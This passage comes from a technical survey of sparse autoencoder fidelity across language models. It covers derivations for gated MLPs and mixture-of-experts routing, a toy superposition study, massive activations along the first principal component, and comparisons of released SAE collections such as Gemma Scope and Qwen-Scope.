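SAE errors are usually far larger than 1%. If an SAE's error has a tenth of the activation's squared length, it is 32% as long as the activation. Even then, the first-order approximation of the normalization is close. For an error orthogonal to $x$, the Jacobian gives a shift of 0.316 relative to the length of the normalized vector, and the exact value is 0.305. The approximation is much less reliable across a whole stack of blocks. The absorption measurements also don't carry over directly to SAEs, because Jing and colleagues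 used isotropic noise, which did little damage in GPT-2.

Any comparison between subject models has to use SAEs at matching depths, since equal relative errors can grow from one layer and shrink from another. There is less evidence on normalization placement. The seven models that Jing and colleagues pruned all use pre-norm, so their results can't show whether sandwich norm changes absorption. The Jacobians also apply only once an error exists. How large an error an SAE of a given width and L0 will make depends on how the activations are distributed.

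## Derivations and toy models: what gated MLPs and expert routing ask of an autoencoder

Feedforward blocks produce a large part of what an SAE has to reconstruct, so replacing a plain MLP with a gated one, or with a set of experts, could make activations easier or harder to encode. Some of these effects can be derived from the algebra of the blocks without training an autoencoder.

### Products inside a gated unit

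Each hidden unit of a gated MLP takes two readings of the block's input $x$ and multiplies them:

$$g=w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x,\qquad u=w_{\text{up}}\cdot x,\qquad a=\sigma(g)\,u.$$

The vectors $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{up}}$ are the unit's rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, and $\sigma$ is now the gate function, SiLU or GELU. The unit adds $a\,w_{\text{down}}$ to the block's output, where $w_{\text{down}}$ is its column of $W_{\text{down}}$. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) defines both versions, along with a bilinear one with no gate function, so $a=gu$. For large positive $g$, SiLU and GELU are both close to $g$ ($\text{SiLU}(5)\approx 4.97$), so the unit is almost bilinear.

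Suppose the input consists of two features, $x=s\,p+t\,q$, with directions $p$ and $q$ and strengths $s$ and $t$. Writing $g_p$ for $w_{\text{gate}}\cdot p$, and so on, the bilinear unit gives

$$a=(s\,g_p+t\,g_q)(s\,u_p+t\,u_q)=s^2g_pu_p+t^2g_qu_q+st\,(g_pu_q+g_qu_p).$$

The last term is a cross-term, because it depends on the product of the two strengths. A plain ReLU unit computes $\max(0,\;s\,w_p+t\,w_q+b)$ and has no such term. While the unit is on, each feature adds its own contribution. The second feature can switch the unit on or off, but it can't multiply the first feature's contribution.

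In the table below, the gate reads only $p$ and the other projection reads only $q$, so that $a=\text{SiLU}(s)\,t$. Both ReLU units read $p+q$.

| $s$ | $t$ | Gated unit | ReLU, no bias | ReLU, bias −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 11.4 | 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 12.0 | 8 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 23.9 | 10 | 7 |

Like the gated unit, a ReLU unit with a negative bias can stay off when only one of the two features is present. But raising $t$ from 2 to 4 adds 2 to an active ReLU unit regardless of $s$, whereas it adds 5.7 to the gated unit when $s=3$ and 12.0 when $s=6$.

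*Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) writes the product of the gate and up projections as a quadratic form, $a=x^\top(w_{\text{gate}}w_{\text{up}}^\top)\,x$. Each entry of the matrix $w_{\text{gate}}w_{\text{up}}^\top$ is the strength of the interaction between two input coordinates. Because $x$ multiplies the matrix on both sides, only the symmetric part of the matrix affects the result, so swapping $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{up}}$ doesn't change the output of a bilinear unit. The swap does affect a SwiGLU or GeGLU unit, because only the gate projection passes through the gate function.

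### Two effective input directions

The product can also be split into two squares:

$$gu=\tfrac14\left[(u+g)^2-(u-g)^2\right].$$

Here $u+g$ is the reading of $x$ along $w_{\text{up}}+w_{\text{gate}}$, and $u-g$ is the reading along $w_{\text{up}}-w_{\text{gate}}$. A large reading along the sum makes the product positive, and a large reading along the difference makes it negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, arrive at the same two directions through the gradient. When $g$ is large and positive, $\sigma(g)\approx g$ and the slope of $\sigma$ is about 1, so

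$$\nabla_x a\approx u\,w_{\text{gate}}+g\,w_{\text{up}}.$$

This is $g\,(w_{\text{up}}+w_{\text{gate}})$ if $u=g$ and $g\,(w_{\text{up}}-w_{\text{gate}})$ if $u=-g$. So a gated unit has two effective input directions, and the sign of $u$ determines which one applies.

In the second case $a$ is negative, and moving $x$ along $w_{\text{up}}-w_{\text{gate}}$ brings $a$ back toward zero. A ReLU feature that approximates the unit in this case therefore needs the opposite input direction, $w_{\text{gate}}-w_{\text{up}}$, and the output direction $-w_{\text{down}}$.

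The derivation assumes that $g$ and $u$ are both large and similar in size. With $g=4$, $u=1$ and perpendicular weights of equal length, the gradient is 31 degrees from the sum direction. In a sample of 300 units from three layers of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the average direction at high activations roughly matched the prediction. Strong positive and strong negative activations were about equally common.

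Shabalin and Piotrowski also describe the two effective directions as nearly orthogonal, which they attribute to $w_{\text{up}}$ and $w_{\text{gate}}$ being nearly orthogonal. That reason is incomplete, because the dot product of their sum and difference is $\lVert w_{\text{up}}\rVert^2-\lVert w_{\text{gate}}\rVert^2$, which is zero when the two vectors have the same length, whatever the angle between them. If they are perpendicular but one is twice as long as the other, the effective directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6 in absolute value.

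In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) examined the weights of 12 gated models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families and found that $w_{\text{up}}$ and $w_{\text{gate}}$ are close to perpendicular in most units. They conclude that a gated unit detects two directions where a ReLU unit detects one. The unit can still use both directions to detect a single concept, which they call double checking, because a direction halfway between two perpendicular vectors has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. A ReLU unit without a bias is active on half of the input space, while a gated unit with perpendicular weights is strongly positive on only about a quarter.

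The two effective directions don't cover weakly negative gate inputs. SiLU is slightly negative for negative inputs, with a minimum of −0.28 near −1.28, so these inputs reverse the sign of the unit's output. Gerstner and Schütze describe a unit in OLMo-7B that usually suppresses the word "again" but reinforces it when the word is already weakly present.

### The cost of gating for transcoders and for SAEs

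A transcoder is a sparse network with the same form as an SAE, except that it takes a feedforward block's input and predicts the block's output. Each of its features measures the input along a single direction. The natural way to copy a gated unit is to use one feature for each sign, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found many features in trained transcoders that line up with one sign of a single unit.

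Such a pair only partly copies a SwiGLU unit. The table below compares the unit with two ReLU features that read $g+u$ and $g-u$ and write in opposite directions. For simplicity, both features have a slope of 1 and no bias.

| $g$ | $u$ | Gated unit | Feature reading $g+u$ | Feature reading $g-u$ | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.9 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
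| 5 | −1 | −5.0 | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| 8 | 1 | 8.0 | 9 | 7 | 2 |

The feature reading $g+u$ has the same score in the first four rows, although the true output ranges from 3.5 to −5.0. Adding the second feature gets the sign right. But whenever both features are active, the pair's output is $(g+u)-(g-u)=2u$, which doesn't depend on the gate, so the pair gives 2 in the last row instead of 8.

Other slopes and biases would fit better, and a transcoder can add features with other directions to follow the curved surface more closely. Each added feature takes up width, and it also raises L0 if it is active on the same tokens. Normalization helps somewhat because it bounds the length of the block's input, and therefore $g$ and $u$, so the approximation only has to hold over a limited range.

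An SAE trained on the block's output avoids this problem because it doesn't have to compute $a$ from $x$. The unit adds $a$ times a fixed vector to the output, and the SAE only has to recover $a$ from the sum of all the units' contributions. A coefficient of 8 has the same effect on the output whether it came from a product or a ReLU.

Gating can still affect an SAE indirectly, in two ways that work against each other:

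- A plain GELU unit almost always contributes in the direction $+w_{\text{down}}$, since GELU never falls below about −0.17. A gated unit contributes strongly in both directions. SAE features can't have negative activations, so a dictionary built from units would need two features for each one. For a layer of Gemma 3 4B with 10,240 units, that is 20,480 directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions.
- Products tend to have heavy tails. If $g$ and $u$ are independent standard normal variables, the kurtosis of $gu$ is 9, compared with 3 for either variable alone. Shabalin and Piotrowski observed activations sharply peaked at zero with heavy tails on both sides. When a few large coefficients account for most of the variance, a sparse code loses less.

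The algebra doesn't determine which effect is larger, and an SAE can learn directions that don't correspond to any single unit. Both effects should be weaker on the residual stream, where one block's output is only one term in a long sum.

A transcoder's errors in copying a gated MLP may come partly from the training procedure or from limited width, so they don't prove that the MLP's products are the cause. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained students with the same gated architecture to imitate one MLP of Gemma 3 4B, using 80,000 steps of 4,096 tokens each. The student with all 10,240 units could have copied the MLP perfectly, but it reached an FVU of 0.023, and only 72.6% of the original units had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7 on both the input and the output side. With an eighth of the units, the FVU was 0.152 and 0.9% had a counterpart.

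### Splitting an SAE feature by expert

The output of an MoE layer, whose experts are usually gated MLPs themselves, is

$$y=\sum_{j\in A}g_j\,u_j,$$

where $A$ is the set of selected experts. From here on, $g_j$ is the router's weight for expert $j$ and $u_j$ is that expert's output vector. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained SAEs on this output in Qwen3-30B-A3B. If $w_i$ is the encoder row of feature $i$ and $b_i$ its bias, the feature's score before the TopK step is

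$$z_i=w_i\cdot y+b_i=\sum_{j\in A}g_j\,(w_i\cdot u_j)+b_i.$$

The split is exact because a dot product distributes over a sum. Suppose three experts are active with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their outputs have dot products of 4, 1 and −2 with the encoder row, and the bias is −0.5. The score is then 2.0 + 0.3 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.4, and the first expert contributes the most to it.

The TopK step does not split in this way, because whether a feature stays active depends on the scores of all the others. A strongly negative term can also push a feature out of the active set, and statistics of active features then omit it. Zhuo and colleagues count only positive terms for this reason. If a second normalization follows the experts, as in a sandwich-norm design, the split still works for an SAE that reads the normalized output. However, every term is then divided by a length that depends on all the active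 experts together.

A transcoder for an MoE layer takes the layer's input, so it has to reproduce both the router's choice of experts and the products inside each selected expert.

### Fewer active experts, more outputs to cover

Expert routing leads to two opposed predictions about reconstruction. The first is based on how little of the layer each token uses. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, each layer has 256 routed experts and one shared expert, each with 512 hidden units, or 131,584 in total. A token passes through eight routed experts and the shared one, which together have 4,608 units, 3.5% of the total. If different experts produce different features, each token should need only a few features, and an SAE with a low L0 should reconstruct the activations well.

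This argument has a gap. One expert's 512 units can produce outputs in a subspace of at most 512 dimensions, a quarter of the model's width of 2,048. But nine experts together have more than twice as many units as the model's width, so their combined output could point in any direction. Routing makes the code sparser only if each expert uses few features at a time or if one or two experts supply most of the output.

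Over a whole corpus, on the other hand, every expert gets used, and one dictionary has to cover them all. How much width this takes depends on how much the experts have in common. Suppose each of $N$ experts needs $m$ features, and a fraction $\rho$ of these are the same for every expert. The dictionary then needs

$$M=m\,[\rho+N(1-\rho)]$$

features. With $m=1{,}000$ and $N=128$, this is 128,000 features if the experts share nothing, 64,500 if they share half and 13,700 if they share 90%. Zhuo and colleagues' measurements on Qwen3-30B-A3B suggest that most pairs of experts have few main features in common.

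A similar count applies to transcoders. With one feature for each sign of each unit, the 131,584 units of a Qwen3.5-35B-A3B layer require 263,168 features, slightly more than a 262,144-feature transcoder has. On a layer of the dense Gemma 3 4B, a transcoder of the same size has almost 13 features for each sign of each unit.

Experimenters could tell the two effects apart by varying L0 and width separately. If sparsity matters more, an MoE model should have a lower FVU than a comparable dense model at small L0. If coverage matters more, it should have a higher FVU that falls faster as the dictionary widens. The coverage penalty need not be large. If an MoE layer were only as hard to encode as a dense layer with a dictionary one-eighth the size, FVU would rise by about 0.06 under Gao and colleagues' formula, for 32 active features and a width of a million.

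### A toy model of superposition in experts

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, looked for evidence on the favourable prediction in very small networks. They studied superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions by letting feature directions overlap. This overlap makes sparse features hard to recover. A dense network benefits from superposition because rarely active features can use the same dimensions at different times. In an MoE network, the router already keeps unneeded dimensions idle, so there may be less to gain from sharing dimensions.

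The inputs are synthetic. Each has $n$ features, and each feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. An expert compresses the input to $m$ numbers with a matrix $W^e$ and tries to reconstruct it as $\text{ReLU}((W^e)^\top W^ex+b^e)$. A learned router picks the top $k$ experts and averages their reconstructions by router weight. In the main comparison there are 100 features, and every model has 20 hidden dimensions in total:

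| Model | Experts | Dimensions per expert | Active experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| MoE | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| MoE | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| MoE | 20 | 1 | 5 |

The measure of superposition is the number of features per dimension. A fully represented feature has a weight vector of length about 1, so the sum of all squared weights roughly counts the features that a model stores. Dividing by the number of dimensions gives a score that exceeds 1 under superposition. For an MoE model, the formula is

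$$\frac1k\sum_e p_e\,\frac{\lVert W^e\rVert_F^2}{m},$$

where $p_e$ measures how much the router uses expert $e$. Chaudhari and colleagues call a model more monosemantic when it has less superposition. They do not require single hidden units to match single features, which is the more common meaning of the word.

The dense model had the most features per dimension, and the score fell as the number of experts rose. This drop is hard to interpret because the experts also became narrower and $k$ changed. The formula may also contribute to the drop. Chaudhari and colleagues describe $p_e$ both as the probability that expert $e$ is used and as its average router weight after renormalization. Probabilities of use add up to $k$, so dividing by $k$ gives an average, but renormalized weights already add up to 1. Dividing those by $k$ would lower the score of any model with more active experts, even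 if nothing else changed.

The mixture-of-experts models had less superposition but higher reconstruction loss than the dense model. The difference was roughly 0.03 to 0.08 across all levels of sparsity, and it narrowed as the number of experts grew. Some experts also still had overlapping features. In 100 models with ten experts each and ordinary random initialization, 461 of the 1,000 experts stored no feature monosemantically.

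A second experiment examined phase changes, in which a small change in a feature's sparsity or importance can abruptly switch it from being ignored to having its own dimension, or to sharing one, in dense toy models. Chaudhari and colleagues used networks with two or three features and one active expert. They trained ten networks for each setting and kept the one with the lowest loss. The dense networks showed the abrupt boundaries. With more experts the transitions were mostly gradual, and at sparsities from about 0.48 to 0.7, several setups gave a mixture of outcomes. The networks compared had equal numbers of active parameters, so the MoE networks had more parameters in total and more room to give a feature its own dimension.

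Chaudhari and colleagues caution that their features are synthetic, independent and much simpler than natural ones, and that the results may not carry over to real MoE models. The results also do not bear directly on SAEs, because the toy measure describes the hidden layer inside each expert, while an SAE usually reads the MoE layer's output or the residual stream. In the toy model, that output is already a list of separate features, so an SAE would have nothing to untangle. The study makes the favourable prediction more plausible but does not test it.

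### When an error changes the routing

Routing also affects what happens to an SAE's error in later layers. A router scores each expert with a dot product, $r_j=v_j\cdot x$, so expert $i$ ranks above expert $j$ wherever $(v_i-v_j)\cdot x>0$. Chaudhari and colleagues show that with one active expert, the inputs sent to each expert form a convex cone. With several active experts, each expert's region is a union of such cones. In both cases, making $x$ longer or shorter doesn't change which experts are chosen. An error changes the routing only if it has a component along the difference between two experts' router vectors.

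Suppose that in a model with eight active experts, the eighth has a score of 1.50 and the ninth a score of 1.48. If an SAE's error raises the ninth score by 0.01, the same experts stay active and the output changes only slightly. If the error raises it by 0.03, the ninth expert leads by 0.01 and replaces the eighth. The output then jumps. At a near tie, the new expert gets almost the same weight as the one it replaces, so

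$$\Delta y\approx g_8\,(u_9-u_8).$$

The Jacobians of the previous section describe small, smooth changes and do not capture such a jump.

The weight of the last selected expert limits the damage. At layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, Zhuo and colleagues report average weights of 0.231 for the first expert and 0.074 for the eighth. If every expert's output has length 10, swapping the eighth expert for another makes the layer's output jump by at most 1.48, or by about 1.05 if the two experts' outputs are perpendicular. If all eight selected outputs are also perpendicular to one another, the layer's output has a length of about 3.8, so a jump of 1.05 is 28% of its length. In a residual stream ten times as long as the layer's output, the same jump is about 3%.

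Displacing the most important expert takes a much larger error. Router weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so a ratio of 0.231 to 0.074 corresponds to a score difference of about 1.14, compared with 0.02 in the example. The effect of a swap also depends on the number of active experts. When $k$ weights add up to 1, the smallest is at most $1/k$, which is 12.5% for the eight active experts of Qwen3 and 25% for the four of gpt-oss. With a single active expert and a weight of 1, a swap replaces the whole output.

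Swaps can accumulate over layers. If an error had an independent 5% chance of causing a swap in each of 24 later layers, 71% of tokens would have at least one swap. The 5% is invented. The real rate depends on how often the lowest-scoring selected expert and the highest-scoring unselected one are nearly tied, and on how far typical SAE errors move their scores.

The loss increase includes the effect of reconstruction error on later routers, but FVU does not, because it compares activations before the error reaches those routers. So if SAEs on a dense model and an MoE model have the same FVU, the loss increase could still be larger for the MoE model.

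## One autoencoder recipe applied to ten models

The derivations don't determine how large an SAE's error will be on a real model. A direct way to measure it is to train the same kind of SAE on many models, as Delisle and Tan did with ten models from five families: GPT-2, four sizes of Pythia, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The SAE's design, relative width and L0 were held fixed, so they can't explain differences in fidelity. But the models differ in size, training data and several architectural choices at once, so the comparison can show that fidelity varies between models, but not which difference is responsible.

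### Recipe and results

For each model, Delisle and Tan recorded the residual stream after a middle layer on five million tokens of Wikipedia text from WikiText-103. They cut each passage to at most 128 tokens and kept the beginning-of-text tokens that some tokenizers add. They trained TopK SAEs on these activations with 64 active features and an expansion factor of 4, usually with five random seeds. They then measured FVU on 200,000 other WikiText tokens. They measured loss increase for one seed, on about 18,000 predictions. They give neither score for Llama 3.1 70B.

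| Subject model | Width | PC1 share | Total FVU | Content FVU | Loss increase (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 0.081 |
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 81.9% | 0.0204 | 0.113 | 0.176 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 93.1% | 0.0103 | 0.149 | 0.159 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 95.5% | 0.0128 | 0.284 | 0.238 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 0.089 |
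| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3,584 | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 0.115 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 77.6% | 0.0467 | 0.208 | 0.089 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 0.080 |

In all nine models, most of the variance lies along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). Delisle and Tan attribute this to massive activations, which are very large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens. A few such tokens are enough to produce the effect. Suppose one token in 100 lies 1,000 units from the mean of the others, and the others are typically 30 units from that mean. The outliers contribute $0.01\times0.99\times1{,}000^2=9{,}900$ to the variance and the ordinary tokens contribute about 890, so one direction holds 92% of the total variance.

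### From total FVU to content FVU

By Pythagoras' theorem, each squared error is the sum of a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it. Each activation's squared distance from the mean splits in the same way. Summing over tokens and dividing by the total variance gives

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}=w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}}+(1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}},$$

where $w_1$ is the PC1 share. The SAEs reconstructed PC1 so accurately that errors along it made up less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping the first term leaves

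$$\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}\approx\frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1-w_1}.$$

This approximation matched the measured ratios to within 0.2%. The table below applies it to three rounded PC1 shares.

| PC1 share | Content FVU ÷ total FVU | Total FVU when content FVU is 0.2 | Total FVU of an SAE that captures only PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 (Qwen-2.5-7B) | 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| 0.970 (GPT-2) | 33 | 0.006 | 0.03 |
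| 0.700 (Gemma 2 9B) | 3.3 | 0.06 | 0.3 |

The last column describes an SAE that gets PC1 exactly right and returns the mean in every other direction. On Qwen-2.5-7B, this SAE would explain 99.9% of the variance while encoding one number per token. The ratio is very sensitive to $w_1$ when $w_1$ is close to 1. Qwen's PC1 share on the test text was 0.99888, which gives a ratio of 893 instead of 1,000.

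Content FVU leaves out a direction that the models use. When Delisle and Tan fixed the PC1 coefficient at its average, the loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44 nats in Qwen-2.5-7B and from 2.60 to 4.61 in Llama 3.1 8B. When they instead used the average for each token position, the loss rose by no more than 0.004 nats in GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B and both Gemma models, but it still rose by 1.86 nats in Qwen. In the other four models, PC1 apparently carries little that the token's position doesn't already determine, so an SAE deserves little credit for reconstructing it.

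### Rankings under the three scores

Qwen-2.5-7B has the lowest total FVU of the nine models, about a twelfth of the next lowest, but the highest content FVU, at 0.330. The two Gemma models have the highest total FVUs, but their content FVUs are mid-range.

Neither total FVU nor content FVU predicts the loss increase. Their rank correlations with it across the nine models are −0.08 and 0.15. Pythia-70M has the lowest content FVU but the second-highest loss increase. Loss increase also varies a lot within one architecture. It ranges from 0.108 to 0.238 nats across the four Pythia models, while all the models from other families lie between 0.080 and 0.115.

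Width predicts content FVU much better than model family does, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between width and FVU. This may be partly due to the fixed L0 of 64, which is 12.5% of the dimensions in Pythia-70M but only 1.6% in Pythia-6.9B. Isolating any effect of architecture therefore requires comparing models of similar width, and the recipe's treatment of PC1 complicates even those comparisons.

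### The cost of encoding PC1

An SAE could reconstruct PC1 with one feature that points along it, or with several that point only partly along it if their other components cancel. If PC1 is the direction (1, 0), a single feature with a score of 8 gives (8, 0). Two features with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) and scores of 5 each also give (8, 0). TopK training does not favor the single feature as long as the limit on active features leaves room for the pair, and Delisle and Tan found that SAEs trained from different seeds reconstructed PC1 from different sets of features.

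Deleting one member of such a set causes a large error because the sideways parts no longer cancel. In the example, removing either feature leaves an error of length 5. These features therefore rank as very important even though another training run would not reproduce them. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the loss rose when they set each one to zero, and counted a feature as reproducible if another run produced a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and the three larger Pythia models, only 4–13% of the top 50 features were reproducible, compared with 47–63% of all features in regular use. In the two Gemma models, 87% and 92% of the top 50 were reproducible.

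The training objective matters here as much as the subject model. A penalty on the size of the scores favours the single feature in the example, because its score of 8 is smaller than the pair's total of 10. Adding such a penalty on GPT-2 raised the reproducible share of the top 50 from 6% to 95%, while L0 and content FVU changed by less than 1%. SAEs that combine a ReLU with this kind of penalty showed no problem on any of the eight models tested.

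Encoding PC1 in this way also uses up active features. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active features pointed partly along PC1. On ordinary tokens, the number was about 3 in GPT-2 and 1 in Pythia-1.4B, but 27 in Qwen, which left Qwen's SAEs about 37 active features for everything else.

To avoid this problem, Delisle and Tan removed the PC1 component from each activation, trained the SAE on the rest, and added the exact component back to the reconstruction. They call this PC1 bypass. It lowered content FVU in every model, by 0.8% in Gemma 2 9B and by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Qwen's loss increase fell from 0.115 to 0.065 nats, which moved it from sixth place to first among the nine models. The bypass stores one extra number per token, but this explains little of Qwen's improvement, since an SAE with 63 active features plus the PC1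 coefficient kept 99.4% of the gain.

The nine models include three pairs of equal width, which also have SAEs with the same number of features:

| Width | Models | Content FVU, standard | Content FVU, PC1 bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | GPT-2 / Pythia-160M | 0.141 / 0.149 | 0.137 / 0.147 |
| 3,584 | Gemma 2 9B / Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.217 / 0.330 | 0.215 / 0.218 |
| 4,096 | Llama 3.1 8B / Pythia-6.9B | 0.255 / 0.284 | 0.243 / 0.278 |

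With standard SAEs, the sandwich-norm Gemma model looks much easier to encode than the pre-norm Qwen model. The bypass removes almost all of this gap, so the gap came from how a TopK SAE handles PC1 rather than from the rest of the activations. The gap between Llama and Pythia-6.9B remains but is not large. For comparison, doubling the width of the SAE on GPT-2 lowered content FVU from 0.149 to 0.131, and doubling the number of active features lowered it to 0.113.

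### What changes the PC1 share

A model's PC1 share depends heavily on which tokens the experimenter includes. Delisle and Tan recomputed PC1 without the first position of each passage, then without special tokens as well. They also ran Llama and Gemma without the automatic beginning-of-text token.

| Subject model | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens | All tokens, no beginning-of-text token added |
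|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% | – |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 98.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% | – |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% | 8.8% |

In GPT-2 and Llama, nearly all of PC1's dominance comes from the first token. Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B have massive activations at other positions too. In Pythia-1.4B, 2.9% of tokens have extremely long activations, but only about 1.3% of tokens come first in their passage. Llama's result also depends on the beginning-of-text token. Without that token, the PC1 share was 98.2%, and leaving out the first position lowered it only to 91.3%. A standard SAE experiment on Llama can therefore produce a PC1 share of 3% or over 90% with the same model weights, depending on whether it includes the beginning-of-text token and whether it leaves out the first position.

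Passage length also matters, because first tokens make up a smaller share of longer passages. Delisle and Tan tested one publicly released SAE for Pythia-160M on text cut into pieces of different lengths. Lengthening the pieces from 128 to 2,049 tokens lowered the PC1 share from 88% to 33% and raised total FVU about fivefold, from 0.024 to 0.119. Content FVU fell slightly, from 0.194 to 0.178. The high PC1 shares in the main comparison partly reflect its short Wikipedia passages.

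Depth affects PC1's share of the variance just as much. In Pythia-160M, the share was 5% in the embeddings, 21% after layer 1 (counting from 0) and 93% after layer 3. It stayed near or above 90% through layer 7 and then mostly declined, and the final normalization reduced it to 6%. In Pythia-1.4B, the share was 94% at layer 3 and 93% at layer 12, but only 11% at layer 23, the last one. A layer with a low PC1 share can still be hard to encode. With an SAE at the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, the model's loss was 0.44 nats higher than with one at layer 12.

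Delisle and Tan also ran the same measurement on three untrained copies of Pythia-160M with random weights. PC1 explained between 3.7% and 5.0% of the variance at every layer. The architecture alone therefore doesn't produce a dominant direction. If it contributes, it does so by affecting how likely training is to create one.

A change to the subject model alone can greatly alter total FVU, as an experiment on the image model DINOv2 shows. The experiment added an extra token, called a register, and redirected the output of 50 neurons that produce massive activations into it. This lowered the PC1 share of the image tokens from 96% to 4% without retraining the model. Total FVU rose about thirtyfold, from 0.013 to 0.415, while content FVU rose only from 0.343 to 0.429. Total FVU alone would therefore greatly overstate how much harder the activations had become to reconstruct.

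### Released SAEs

Most people use SAEs that someone else has released, and each collection has its own conventions. Delisle and Tan used WikiText-103 to evaluate several collections, including Gemma Scope, its successor Gemma Scope 2 for Google's Gemma 3 models, and Llama Scope for Llama 3.1 8B. The table lists one SAE per subject model, each from a layer near the middle except GPT-2's.

| Collection and subject model | Layer | SAE width | L0 | Total FVU | Content FVU | Ratio |
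|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 2B | 12 | 16K | 42 | 0.245 | 0.305 | 1.25 |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 9B | 21 | 128K | 58 | 0.175 | 0.272 | 1.56 |
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 1B | 13 | 64K | 60 | 0.113 | 0.248 | 2.20 |
| Llama Scope, Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 128K | 35 | 0.318 | 0.325 | 1.02 |
| OpenAI, GPT-2 | 8 | 128K | 32 | 0.146 | 0.151 | 1.03 |
| Qwen-Scope, Qwen3-8B, all tokens | 18 | 64K | 50 | 0.225 | 20.8 | 92 |
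| Qwen-Scope, Qwen3-8B, extreme tokens removed | 18 | 64K | 50 | 0.329 | 0.337 | 1.03 |

Over all the SAEs tested, the median ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs. It was 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 and 98.8 for Qwen-Scope on unfiltered text. The differences say more about preprocessing than about the models:

- Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope leave out special tokens. For Llama, this removes nearly all of PC1's dominance.
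- With the unit-length rescaling in OpenAI's SAEs, a massive activation can't outweigh the rest. When Delisle and Tan scored one of them on the original activations instead, the ratio rose from 1.03 to 10.9.
- Qwen-Scope's SAEs never learned to reconstruct the extreme activations that the Qwen Team filtered out, and they fail badly on them. A cutoff at five times the median norm removed only 0.8% of the tokens, but it brought the ratio at layers 7 and 18 down to about 1.03.

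The approximation for content FVU does not always hold in the Qwen-Scope results. At layer 7, PC1 held 99.71% of the variance, so the approximation predicts a ratio of about 345. The measured ratio for the SAE with an L0 of 50 was 175, because about half of the error lay along PC1.

Leaving out extreme tokens gives a cleaner score, but it causes a problem when the SAE is inserted at every position. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on GPT-2 with and without such tokens. The two did about equally well on ordinary tokens, with content FVUs of 0.134 and 0.136. When reconstructions replaced the activations at every position, GPT-2's loss was 4.11 nats with the standard SAE and 5.32 with the filtered one. Users of a filtered SAE should therefore keep the original activations at extreme tokens.

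We can't use the table to rank the subject models by how easy they are to encode, because L0 ranges from 32 to 60, the expansion factor ranges from 7 to 171, and the training text differs between collections. The FVU for the GPT-2 SAE is also measured on rescaled activations.

### Residual stream, attention and feedforward sites

All of these measurements come from the residual stream, and they may not carry over to attention and feedforward outputs, because the three sites rank differently in different models. For Gemma 2, Lieberum and colleagues found the largest loss increase on the residual stream and roughly equal FVU at all three sites. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs at the same three sites in every layer of the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. In both models, SAEs on the residual stream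 and on feedforward outputs preserved the model's performance better than those on attention outputs.

The residual stream thus comes out worst in one study and near the top in the other, but the two results may be consistent. Both papers call their score delta LM loss, but Lieberum et al. report the rise in loss itself, while He et al. describe theirs as the extent to which the model's original performance can be recovered. If He et al. divide the rise in loss by the rise from removing the activation, as the loss recovered metric does, the ranking can reverse, because removing the residual stream raises loss far more than removing one attention block.

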